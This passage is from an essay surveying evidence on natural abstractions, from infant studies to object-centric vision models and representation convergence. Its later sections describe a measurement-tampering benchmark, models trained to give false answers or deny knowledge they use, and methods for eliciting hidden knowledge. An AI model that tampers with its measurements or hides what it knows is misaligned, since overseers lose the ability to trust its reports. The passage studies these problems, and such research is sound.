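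Experience does matter to some extent. Wood and colleagues note that chicks raised with objects that visibly jump develop impaired object permanence. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks could recognise objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. But many of the chicks in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* learned to recognise an object from new angles after seeing only three images of it. So little data is enough only for a learner with a strong head start, as in Wentworth's example of children learning words.

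Unlike the vault's predictor, the chicks also want to find an object hidden behind a screen, so they have a reason to keep track of it.

### Reaching for the bear

Infants begin to interpret other people's goals at nearly the same age. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (2023) describes Amanda Woodward's 1998 experiments, in which infants watched a person reach repeatedly for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right. The toys then swapped places, and the person reached either for the bear in its new place or for the ball, which was now where the bear had been. Infants of six and nine months looked longer when she reached for the ball, even though her arm moved exactly as before. Apparently, they had understood her earlier reaches as aimed at the bear.

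Infants did not show this pattern when an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy, so they were not simply responding to which toy something touched. Five-month-olds showed the pattern, but more weakly.

The source of this ability is less clear. *Knowing before doing* (Liu and Almeida, 2022) reviews studies of infants too young to reach for things themselves. In some studies, infants wore "sticky mittens" that let them pick up toys, and afterwards they expected other people to reach efficiently for particular objects. In others, infants had the same expectations without any such practice, though only under some conditions. If practice is essential, infants may understand reaching partly by analogy with their own bodies, and a system with no arms would have to learn about reaching in some other way.

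These results weaken the idea that infants understand goals much later than objects, or that goals are much harder to understand. But a reach for a bear is an unusually easy goal to identify, because the bear is visible and switching the toys' positions once separates the goal from the path of the arm. No such switch would let an observer distinguish the thief from the courier. An infant must also pick out the toys and the hand before she can connect them, so this simple kind of goal depends on the concept of an object.

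### Helpers and hinderers

The laboratory evidence on harm is much less straightforward. In a well-known 2007 study, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden character with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. Then either a "helper" pushed the climber up or a "hinderer" pushed it down. When offered a choice between the two, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. Infants also preferred a neutral character to the hinderer, which suggested that they disliked hindering as well as liked helping.

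If each infant had chosen by coin toss, at least 26 of the 28 would have picked the helper in about one in 660,000 studies, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* points out that the climber bounced when it reached the top, so infants might have liked whichever character they associated with bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested this against a social explanation and concluded that infants' preferences depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal.

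Other laboratories have struggled to reproduce the preference. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) describes a repeat of the hill study that used animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin, in which 16 of 32 infants chose the helper. In another version of the experiment, which uses puppets and a box with a toy inside, 75% of nine-month-olds originally chose the helper. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) reports two failed attempts to replicate that result.

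The largest test is ManyBabies 4, run by 37 laboratories on five continents, with Hamlin among its authors. In *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca, Yuen and colleagues report that the laboratories tested 1,018 infants aged between five and a half and ten and a half months, and included 567 in the analysis. In the main condition, 49.34% of infants chose the helper. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.85% preferred the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance or from the other.

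It is too early to conclude that infants cannot tell help from hindrance. *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024), a blog post by a member of the project, points out that all the laboratories used the same videos. However many infants took part, the study tested only one of many possible displays, and that display may have been a poor one (some people thought it was too fast). The post allows that the original finding may have been wrong, or that nobody yet knows how to produce the effect reliably.

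Some newer evidence supports a preference for helpers. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, infants looked longer at characters who had helped someone with a ball. These infants were slightly older, the ball scenario may produce a larger effect than the hill scenario, and looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach. But the infants had difficulty with characters who sometimes helped and sometimes hindered.

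For now, the evidence for an early and universal concept of harm is much weaker than the evidence for an early concept of an object. Even a reliable preference would establish fairly little, because the baseline in the hill study is obvious. The climber has just failed on its own, and the infant sees it end up higher or lower than the point it reached alone. Nothing in these experiments resembles the dispute about what a doctor owes her patients.

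### Words for things and words for relations

In *Why Nouns Are Learned before Verbs* (1982), the psychologist Dedre Gentner argued that the world separates people, animals and solid things from their surroundings, so a child only has to attach words to things she has already picked out. The world does much less, in her view, to determine how movements and relations are divided up. Languages divide them differently, and a child has to learn how her own language does it.

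In "the diamond rolled into the vault", the English verb gives the manner of movement and "into" gives the direction. In Spanish, the verb usually gives the direction and the manner is added separately, as in "the diamond entered the vault rolling". Both languages have nouns for the diamond and the vault. Gentner supported her argument with records of children's first words in six languages. Nouns outnumbered verbs in all six.

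If she is right, objects are the most favourable case to generalise from. Intending and harming are relations that connect a person to an outcome or one person to another, so agreement about objects would be a poor guide to agreement about intentions or harm.

In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (2020), Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan tested how well meanings match across languages. For 1,010 meanings in 41 languages, they identified each word's neighbours in meaning using statistics about which words occur in similar contexts. If the neighbours of the French word for "chair" are mostly translations of the neighbours of the English word, the two words are well aligned.

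Words for numbers, quantities and family relations aligned best, while words for natural kinds, artefacts and common actions aligned much less well. Languages aligned more closely when they were historically related, or when their speakers lived near each other or had similar cultures.

So objects did not come first. Family relations ranked high even though "aunt" names a relation between people and not anything with a shape. But words for relatives, like numbers, form a system in which each term constrains the others, and that structure may make concepts easy to share even when they are far from physical. Harm does not obviously belong to such a system, although some legal terms for it might.

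The result does not refute Gentner, because her claim is about picking out individual things, whereas Thompson and colleagues measured how people write about kinds of thing. Speakers of two languages could agree perfectly about where one chair ends and the next begins, but their words for "chair" would still align poorly on this measure if one group wrote about chairs mostly in connection with dining and the other mostly in connection with offices.

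Speakers of the same language also differ in what they mean by common nouns. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Martí, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked people how similar various animals were to one another and which features they had, and asked the same about American politicians. From the answers, they estimated that people hold at least ten to thirty distinct versions of a common noun's meaning. People were mostly unaware of this and overestimated how many others shared their version.

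Two people may disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a seal and still pick out the same penguins at the zoo, so this kind of disagreement is weaker evidence against natural abstractions than it sounds. To find out whether the diamond is in the vault, people need to agree only about which thing is the diamond. The disagreement matters more for harm, because people who associate different features with the word may well classify real cases differently.

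### The chairman who did not care

In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe studied what influences judgements of intention. He told people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman whose vice-president tells him that a new programme will raise profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment.

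Most people (82%) said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Knobe told others the same story with "help" in place of "harm". The chairman was just as indifferent, but only 23% said that he helped the environment intentionally. Knobe's study had 78 participants. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), a replication project, repeated the comparison with nearly 8,000 people and found an effect at least as large.

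The same description predicts the chairman's behaviour in both stories. He wants profit, and he would drop the programme if it lost money. Ward and colleagues' causal definition of intention also gives the same answer in both, because he would still have a reason to go ahead if the change in the environment were guaranteed whatever he did. Most people's use of "intentionally" departs from this description only in the story where the side effect is bad, and that is the only relevant difference between the stories.

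Philosophers disagree about why. One explanation is that people know the chairman did not intend the harm, but call it intentional because they want to blame him and the question gives them no better way to do so. Knobe came to argue that moral judgement is part of the ordinary concept of intentional action. If the first explanation is right, a predictor's variable for what the chairman wants could match the human concept of intention fairly well, and only people's use of the word "intentional" would be misleading. If Knobe is right, the match is incomplete, and a system needs information about what people consider bad to predict what they would call intentional.

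In either case, people agree remarkably well. The boundary depends on moral opinion but is still easy to predict, so agreement among people is not enough to show that a boundary lies in the environment.

### What people count as one object

Moral and practical concerns also affect judgements about ordinary objects, so they matter more to the inference than they would if they affected only judgements about intention and harm.

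People's purposes seem to matter least when they predict how things will move. In experiments by Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *An Approximate Representation of Objects Underlies Physical Reasoning*, one irregular shape moved towards a second and stopped just short of it, and then the second moved off. Participants rated how far the first shape had caused the movement, and they saw more causation when the gap lay inside a hollow in the second shape than when an equal gap lay next to a bulge, as if the hollow were filled in. Li and colleagues conclude that people track objects as coarse "bodies" and keep a finer shape for recognising them. This is good evidence for the sort of short summary that the case for objects requires, and there is no sign that the summary depends on people's purposes.

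Judging whether something is still the same object is a different task. Rips and Hespos, in *Divisions of the Physical World*, describe an experiment in which participants imagined a machine that copied every particle of a lion named Fred, destroyed the originals and assembled the copies somewhere else. Participants said the result was still Fred on over 90% of trials. When some of the particles were copies from another animal, they said so on fewer than 50%. Rips and Hespos take such results to show that identity depends more on the causal link between a thing's earlier and later stages than on its material.

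Most participants therefore accepted the kind of copying for Fred that Christiano rejected for strawberries. People may treat a named lion and a strawberry differently, but a theory based only on looking for the usual cause doesn't specify which causes preserve identity.

Which object people consider the original also depends on what kind of thing it is. In another experiment that Rips and Hespos describe, every part of a star-shaped object was replaced, and someone reassembled the old parts elsewhere. Adults and seven-year-olds said the one with new parts was the original when the object was a creature like a starfish, but chose the one with the old parts when it was a paperweight.

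Rose's *Mentalizing Objects* brings together experiments in which purpose has an even stronger influence. In one, a man finds a glowing rock containing microorganisms that feed on its minerals. When the organisms begin to die and the rock begins to fade, he smashes it into three pieces with a hammer. Participants read one of two versions, in which the rock was broken in the same way. They said that the rock had survived if the organisms could then reach fresh minerals and the glow returned, but that he had destroyed it if the glow went out.

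Rose found similar effects on people's judgements about whether several things make up a single thing. In one story, a man ties two pieces of rope together to drag an old water heater. People were more likely to count the tied ropes as a single object if the heater moved than if it didn't. In another, an avalanche scatters rocks across a lawn. People were more likely to say the rocks composed something if the owner thought their arrangement had a purpose.

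De Freitas and colleagues propose that people track value more than purpose. In their example, a university in Nazi-era Germany is divided between scholarship and propaganda. People were more likely to say that the same university still existed if it became entirely scholarly than if it became entirely propagandist. Rose replies that purpose largely explains such effects. He also argues that the everyday view of objects rests on a false picture of nature as full of agency, so philosophers should give it no weight. If he is right that the picture is false, an AI system that learned only from the physical world would have no reason to share this part of the human concept of an object.

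This evidence makes the first half of the inference less secure than it looked, because "object" in ordinary use means more than a summary of where matter will go. But the experimenters deliberately chose cases where cohesion and continuity leave the answer open. Anyone can see that a diamond is on the pedestal and has not moved without knowing its purpose. Purpose would start to matter if a guard dropped the diamond and it split into three. An owner who used it as a cutting tool might say it was still there as long as it cut, while one who had inherited it might say it was gone.

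Some physical things are much harder to track than diamonds, even when purpose is not involved. According to Rips and Hespos, infants can keep count of up to three hidden solid objects but lose count of hidden piles of sand. Infants do know something about how sand and liquids behave, so Rips and Hespos suspect that they have trouble treating a quantity of stuff as a countable thing. The argument from physical objects would therefore be weaker if the vault held gold dust instead of diamonds.

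### One kind of brain

All the people in these studies have the same kind of brain. When infants in different countries divide a scene in the same way, they may do so because any good learner would, or because they inherited the same visual system. Studies of humans alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The chicks extend the evidence beyond mammals, but only to animals with similar brains. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* explains that birds and mammals have corresponding sensory circuits and the same large-scale brain organisation. Wood and colleagues suggest how both might come to expect persistent objects before seeing any. Before birth or hatching, waves of activity cross the retina as connected patches that move along continuous paths. The developing brain strengthens connections between cells that fire in close succession,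 so it could learn about object-like things from these waves. An artificial neural network has no such waves unless someone supplies them.

People also live at similar scales of size and time. We are between one and two metres tall, we notice changes that take seconds or hours, and we live among solids that keep their shape for years. To a mind whose moments lasted centuries, a glacier would look like a river, and most chairs would come and go too quickly to notice. The vault's predictor is closer to our scale because it learns from ordinary footage of a room, but its internal workings need not resemble a brain's.

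Human disagreement is therefore more informative than human agreement. People with similar brains and lives disagree about whether a doctor harmed a patient who died, so there is little reason to expect a machine to settle on one answer from the physical facts. People agree about the rod behind the block, but only a learner without a human brain can show whether that agreement comes from the world or from their similar brains.

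## Experiments on networks where the right answer is known

Artificial neural networks have no evolved visual system, so they are a better test than infants or chicks of what a learner gets from the world itself. Researchers can also set the right answer themselves. They know which pixels belong to which object in a scene they generated by computer, and which fact they trained a model to hide.

### Objects in drawn scenes and in photographs

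*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for finding objects in images without labels. A network first converts the image into a grid of feature vectors. A fixed number of "slots", each able to store one object, then compete for these features over three rounds. Each location divides its attention among the slots in shares that add up to one, so a larger share for one slot leaves less for the others. A decoder turns each slot into a partial picture and a mask, and combines them to reconstruct the image. The network is trained only to make this reconstruction accurate.

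On CLEVR6, a set of computer-drawn scenes with a few simple solids, the network's grouping of the pixels scored 98.8% on the adjusted Rand index. This index measures how well two groupings agree, and a random grouping scores about zero. A version of the network without the competition scored 60.4%.

*Benchmarking and Analysis of Unsupervised Object Segmentation from Real-world Single Images* (2023) reports that such methods do well on synthetic scenes but struggle with photographs of real objects, even against blank backgrounds. On COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, Slot Attention scores 17.2%.

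That figure is the mean best overlap, a stricter measure. For each true object, it takes the best-fitting predicted mask and divides the area the two share by the total area they cover. Two masks of equal size that share half their area score 33%. High scores were easier to get on the adjusted Rand index because Locatello and colleagues left out the background, so a slot could cover an object and much of the wall behind it without lowering the score. The index also tends to be higher for masks that combine several objects. In *When Slots Compete*, Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026) doubled the index from 32 to 64 on one data set by merging overlapping slots, but they consider it too misleading to use in their comparisons.

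So part of the drop from 98.8% to 17.2% comes from using a different metric. But Slot Attention also does badly on realistic synthetic scenes. On MOVi-E, which places 11 to 23 scanned objects in each scene, it scores 24% for overlap. Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, found that Slot Attention did about as well on MOVi-E as dividing the image into regular blocks.

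They blame the training signal. A network that has to reproduce pixels can remove much of its error by matching colours, which identifies objects only if each object has its own colour. Their method, DINOSAUR, keeps the slots but reconstructs the features of DINO, a vision model that was also trained without labels. These features are fairly uniform within an object. DINOSAUR scores about 33% on COCO. A more powerful encoder still produced striped masks when it had to reconstruct pixels, even if it started from DINO's weights.

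Progress since then has been modest. Chatzisavvas and colleagues list 35.0% for SPOT, a later method that uses no labels. *Slot-RAE* (Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen, 2026) compares several methods and reports 32.3% for its own. The highest score in that comparison, 40.6%, is for a method that relies on an image generator trained with captions. A newer version of DINO lowered DINOSAUR's score on COCO from 33.3% to 29.3%, so richer features do not automatically make objects easier to find.

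Yet Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, argue that finding objects is largely a solved problem. They tested two segmentation models, which learn from images with the objects outlined. Without training on MOVi-E, these models scored 63.8% and 69.7% for overlap on it, compared with 29.9% for the best slot method tested. One had trained on only about 151,000 images.

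This helps an owner who wants software to outline the diamond, but it is weaker evidence for natural abstractions, since the outlines give the models human boundaries to copy. The models do show that these boundaries are easy to extend to new scenes once someone has supplied examples. Picking out the right object is a separate problem, and Rubinstein and colleagues found that choosing the relevant mask among many remains difficult.

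When a network isn't given outlines of objects, the objects it finds also depend on its design. Seitzer and colleagues report that one type of decoder tended to put related things into a single slot, while another separated them better. The number of slots also affected whether an object stayed whole or split into parts. The same photographs of two diamonds side by side could therefore produce one "object" or two. This resembles the worry that there may be too many natural abstractions.

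### Models that nobody built to find objects

Most large vision models have no slots. They cut an image into a grid of patches and compute a vector for each. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether these vectors indicate which patches belong together. They trained a probe that takes the vectors *x* and *y* of two patches and calculates

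*P*(same object) = *σ*(*x*ᵀ*W*₁ᵀ*W*₂*y* + *b*)

where the probe learns *W*₁, *W*₂ and *b*, and *σ* converts any number into a probability. Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so a probe that always answered "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The last column below gives the share of the remaining 27.4 percentage points that each probe gained.

| Model | What its training rewards | Probe accuracy | Share of possible gain |
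|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Matching outputs for altered views of one image | 90.2% | 64% |
| Supervised model | Naming the main object | 84.2% | 42% |
| CLIP | Matching images to captions | 82.9% | 38% |
| MAE | Filling in hidden patches | 76.3% | 14% |

Li and colleagues also removed the signal from DINOv2's internal activity, which made the model do worse on other tasks and on its own training objective. The model therefore appears to use this information, which is a stronger result than a successful probe alone.

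But "belonging to the same object" may be a generous name for what the probe reads. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the signal weakens with distance. If *d* is the distance between two patches of one object, the probability that the probe links them is roughly

*P*(*d*) = *a* e^(−*d*/*λ*) + *c*

For a newer DINO model on COCO, *λ* was about 5.5 patches, and the probability fell from 0.69 for close neighbours to 0.44 for patches more than 15 apart. In the main data set, the probe correctly linked 97.5% of pairs within objects covering two to four patches, but only 61.6% within objects covering 64 or more.

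The probe would therefore do well at grouping the patches of a small diamond. It would have more trouble telling two diamonds apart, because it was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same kind than two of different kinds. In photographs from COCO, the difference reached 27.8 points for small objects. The signal that remains over long distances seems to reflect what kind of object a patch belongs to rather than which individual object. Singal worked alone and tested few layers. The signal decayed with distance under all three types of probe, though by different amounts.

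MAE's low score matters for the vault because filling in hidden patches resembles the predictor's job more than DINO's training does. If prediction alone made objects the obvious variables to use, MAE should score well. But when Seitzer and colleagues used MAE's features as the target for DINOSAUR, the overlap score on COCO was 28.1%, about the same as the 27.9% with DINO's features in the same test. So MAE's features contain information about objects, but not in a form that a simple probe can read. A video predictor might likewise have all the information needed to locate a diamond without having a variable for its location.

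### Why every learner needs an assumption

No amount of data can remove the need for choices like the number of slots. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved a general result about disentangled representations, in which each true factor of a scene has its own variable.

Suppose that *d* > 1 independent factors *z* = (*z*₁, …, *z_d*) produce an image *g*(*z*). By the theorem, infinitely many one-to-one functions *f* turn *z* into new factors *f*(*z*) that have exactly the same probability distribution as the old ones, even though each new factor depends on every old one. The new factors can also generate exactly the same images, because inverting *f* recovers *z*, and *g* can then be applied. A learner that sees only images therefore cannot tell the two sets of factors apart.

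For example, let *z*₁ be the position of a diamond and *z*₂ the brightness of a lamp. Suppose that both vary independently and follow the same bell curve, after suitable scaling. Now define

*u*₁ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *u*₂ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2

These mixtures are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A network that stores *u*₁ and *u*₂ can reproduce every image perfectly, and anyone who knows both can calculate the diamond's position as (*u*₁ + *u*₂)/√2. But neither mixture is itself the position, so the network represents the concept only in the weakest sense.

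Locatello and colleagues also tested the problem in practice by training six methods, with six settings each and 50 random starts per setting, on seven sets of simple images, for 12,600 models in all. The random start and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They found no reliable way to identify the good models without the true factors to compare against.

Natural abstractions are still possible under the theorem. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), which discusses the same result, points out that it ignores whatever structure real data may have, and that such structure may favour some solutions over others. The redundancy condition uses this kind of structure. The lamp's brightness can be worked out from any patch of bare wall, but *u*₁ can't, because it also depends on the diamond's position. A search for a variable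 that many patches of the image share will therefore find brightness rather than the mixture *u*₁. This search still relies on an assumption, which enters through the choice of patches and redundancy test.

Other researchers have worked out which assumptions are enough for a learner to recover the true objects in a scene. *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proves that two conditions are enough, even when the objects depend on one another. Roughly, each pixel must depend on only one object, and no object may divide into parts that vary separately. Later papers use different conditions. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) replaces statistical assumptions with assumptions about how the factors generate the data. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) requires, in effect, that small changes in different factors alter the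 image in perpendicular directions.

Calling objects easy therefore means that a few plausible assumptions are enough to identify them. Brady and colleagues' conditions fit solid, opaque objects fairly well, though not shadows or reflections. They are much less plausible for intentions. A man's step towards the door can serve several intentions at once, so it doesn't belong to a single intention the way a pixel belongs to a single object. Another set of assumptions might identify intentions, but Slot Attention's success on coloured solids is not evidence that one would.

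### Orbits without force

A learner can also predict physical objects very well without the concepts that physicists use to explain them. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on the motion of planets until it predicted their paths accurately. They then tested it for Newton's concept of force, according to which two masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at distance *r* attract each other with a force

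*F* = *G m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

Their test, called an inductive bias probe, measures how a model generalises from very little information. They trained the model a little further on a small data set in which the correct output was the force on the planet at each point of its path. A model that already organised orbits in terms of force should need few examples to predict the force elsewhere. But when Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that fitted the model's force predictions, they obtained a nonsensical law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which investigates why this happened, reports the same failure even in a model the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens, the units in which such models read data.

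The result damages the idea that accurate prediction leads every learner to the concepts of human science. But it is less clear that the theory of natural abstractions predicts that a model trained only on orbits would learn the concept of force. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. A few numbers specify an ellipse and a planet's place on it, and any reasonably long stretch of the path reveals the ellipse. The ellipse is therefore close to a natural latent for one orbit. Force becomes much more useful when a learner also has to predict cannonballs and tides, which this model did not have to do.

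The force on a planet is determined by the positions and masses of the planet and the sun, so a model with those quantities could in principle calculate it. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model already leans towards doing so, not just whether it has the information. The imagined predictor that forecasts society without a variable for what anyone wants would be in a similar position.

### Physics from ordinary video

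Experiments with video are more encouraging. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) examines V-JEPA, a model trained on natural video to predict features it has learned itself rather than pixels. Without special training for the tests, it showed an understanding of intuitive physics on synthetic and real videos. Tests in this field often follow research on infants and compare a model's response to a possible event with its response to an impossible one, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen.

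The paper concludes that a learner can acquire this understanding through a general principle, without built-in "core knowledge" of objects. This bears on the chicks that expected objects to persist after growing up in a world where they did not. If a network with no evolutionary history forms a similar expectation from ordinary video, the expectation cannot depend entirely on an animal brain. Unlike those chicks, though, the network learns from a large amount of footage of a world where objects do persist.

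V-JEPA's accuracy varies across conditions, and its understanding depends on the model's size, its training videos and the exact prediction task. The V-JEPA paper leaves open whether the result would hold for videos that resemble what infants see. An opinion paper, *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), questions whether video is enough.

The two studies are consistent with each other. Expecting a ball to come out from behind a screen requires some record that the ball still exists, but not a theory of why it moves the way it does. Objects could therefore be natural abstractions for a video model even if forces are not.

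In the vision experiments, signs of objects were also clearer when training did not reward the exact reproduction of raw images. DINOSAUR succeeded where pixel reconstruction failed, the signal that binds patches together was weakest in MAE, which reconstructs pixels, and V-JEPA predicts learned features instead. The vault's owner wants a model that predicts camera footage, which may be a relatively unfavourable case. However, the models in these experiments are fairly small, and a much larger pixel predictor might have to represent objects clearly to keep improving.

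### Facts that the measurements miss

In all these experiments, the truth is visible or will soon be visible again. But the vault's owner needs to know about a diamond that the sensors may misreport. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger et al., 2023) turned this scenario into a data set.

Each example is a short piece of code that creates a vault, which is a list containing a diamond. A robber and a protector then act on the list. The robber's simplest move removes the last item. If the protector has added a piece of shiny glass after the diamond, the robber takes the glass. The code then takes three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond".

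| What happens | Shine | Hardness | Description | Diamond still there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody removes anything | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| The robber removes the diamond | Fail | Fail | Fail | No |
| The robber removes the glass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and the protector has altered the code behind the other two measurements | Pass | Pass | Pass | No |

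The measurements don't contain the information needed to tell the last row from the first and third, but the code does. A model that reads the code and predicts the measurements has access to that information.

The data set suits the theory of natural latents unusually well. In ordinary cases, the diamond's presence explains why the three measurements agree, and any one of them reveals it. In the last row they also agree, but for separate reasons. If tampering with each measurement succeeded independently in one case in ten, all three would be falsely positive in only one case in a thousand, so a learner could do well enough without representing tampering. A planner that selects for positive measurements would make such cases much more common and give the predictor more reason to track how each measurement came about.

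A model can also have correct information internally while giving false answers. Mallen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, studied language models trained to make systematic errors only in some contexts. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), simple linear probes could recover the correct answers from the models' internal activity even when their stated answers were wrong. Such a model has to represent at least the correct answer and the answer it will give, much as the vault's predictor may represent both the diamond and what a person will believe about it.

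Both benchmarks test what a model represents, but they cannot settle how a reporter would answer after ordinary training, because even if a concept is natural, training may not select the direct translator. The experimenters also know every answer, whereas no person can label the hardest vault cases. Researchers created the quirky models' false answers by making a fairly shallow change to a model that already represented the right ones. A model that had never used the human concept could be much harder to read.

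### Newer tests with planted secrets

Researchers have since planted other kinds of hidden knowledge. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The word did not appear in the training data or the prompt, so the model had to infer it. Both ordinary questioning and methods that examine the model's internal activity recovered the word.

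In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained three families of models to use a fact but deny knowing it. One gave replies that fitted a female user while denying that it knew the user's sex. The most effective method supplied the opening words of a reply and let the model complete them, without examining the model's internals. This works well for secrets that a model can already put into words, but it would be less useful for a model that predicts camera footage, which has no sentences about diamonds to complete.

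Earlier methods train a separate decoder to interpret a model's internal states. *Split Personality Training* instead trains a second persona within the model, which has direct access to those states. This again assumes that the model can express in human terms what it represents.

*MechELK* (2026) combines several methods for locating knowledge in a language model, checking that the knowledge affects the model's behaviour, and bringing it out. It reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of the cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. This result is harder to interpret than success with a planted secret, since a model that answers wrongly may simply not know the right answer.

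### From an object to a judgement of harm

The results so far cover cases ranging from visible objects to hidden facts. They are not measured on the same scale, so the table lists what researchers have tested but does not rank it by difficulty.

| What the experimenter checks | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which pixels form an object, in drawn scenes | Slot Attention | 98.8%, adjusted Rand index without the background |
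| Which pixels form an object, in photographs | Slot Attention and later methods without outlines | 17.2% to 40.6%, mean best overlap |
| Whether two patches share an object | Probe on DINOv2-Large | 90.2% correct, against 72.6% for a constant answer |
| What a language model knows but does not report | *MechELK* | Found in 78.3% of wrong or evasive answers |
| Whether someone came to harm | Few comparable experiments | No comparable figure |

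The conditions also differ between rows. Slot Attention gets no labels and has to find the objects itself. The probe on DINOv2 is trained on pairs of patches that researchers have labelled, so its result shows that the information can be read from the network, but not that anyone could find it without labels. In the experiments on hidden facts, most of the models began as language models trained on human writing, which is full of human concepts. A high score there is therefore weak evidence that a learner without such training would represent the same facts.

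Few experiments test an evaluative label such as harm under the conditions that researchers use for objects. In such an experiment, a network would learn from the world without labels or text about harm, and the experimenter would then check whether it had a variable that matched the true answer. This is difficult partly for practical reasons and partly because there is no true answer until someone chooses a baseline for judging harm.

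A simulation could get round this. In a simulated trial of the drugs discussed earlier, the experimenter would know what happens to each patient with and without treatment. Researchers could give a network medical records that include the enzyme that determines which patients drug B kills, and train it to predict who recovers. They could then probe it for representations of patients who recover only without the drug, and separately of those who would have recovered under standard care. If the network represented both groups about as clearly as DINOv2 represents small objects, the case for harm as a natural abstraction would be much stronger.

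## What large pretrained models represent

Until someone runs such a trial, most of the evidence about harm comes from large models trained on photographs and writing. Researchers evaluate these models by comparing them with one another and with people. They cannot check the models against the true variables behind the data, as they can with a computer-drawn scene, because nobody has a list of those variables for all of human writing.

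### Comparing models by their neighbours

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that neural networks represent data in increasingly similar ways. This seemed to hold even between models trained on images and models trained on text. They suggested that the networks are all approaching a shared statistical model of reality. The idea is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it concerns a model's representation as a whole rather than particular concepts.

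A model turns each input into a vector, a long list of numbers. There is no point in comparing two models' vectors number by number, because the same position in the list can stand for different things. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. Take *n* pictures with captions. For picture *i*, let *A*(*i*) be the *k* other pictures whose vectors are closest to it in a vision model, and let *B*(*i*) be the *k* pictures whose captions are closest to its own caption in a language model. The score is the average overlap:

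*s* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*A*(*i*) ∩ *B*(*i*)| / *k*

The original test used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and *k* = 10. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one pair of models in that setting, which means that the two models share an average of 1.35 of a picture's ten neighbours. Two unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbours, so the agreement is far above chance but far from complete.

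Two models could get a perfect score without using the same variables. The network in the earlier example stored two mixtures of a diamond's position and a lamp's brightness. Those mixtures rotate the axes by 45 degrees, which leaves every distance unchanged, so the network would have exactly the same neighbours as one that stored position and brightness separately. A high score is evidence that two models organise similar information in a similar way, but someone who wants to find the diamond would still have to find the axis that encodes its position.

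### What the models share

Raw similarity scores can also rise without the models being any more similar. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two causes. Some measures give higher scores to models with longer vectors, even when the vectors are unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models get more chances to match by luck. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and counted only similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced.

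Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares how two models arrange a whole set of items. The correction lowered its correlation with the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them or on the overall arrangement.

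In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that this comparison changes two things at once, because CKA is global and also depends on distances. They instead used a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that joins all the items. More capable models shared more of these links even after the correction. When the researchers also required the linked items to be similarly far apart in both models, the trend flattened for both neighbours and trees.

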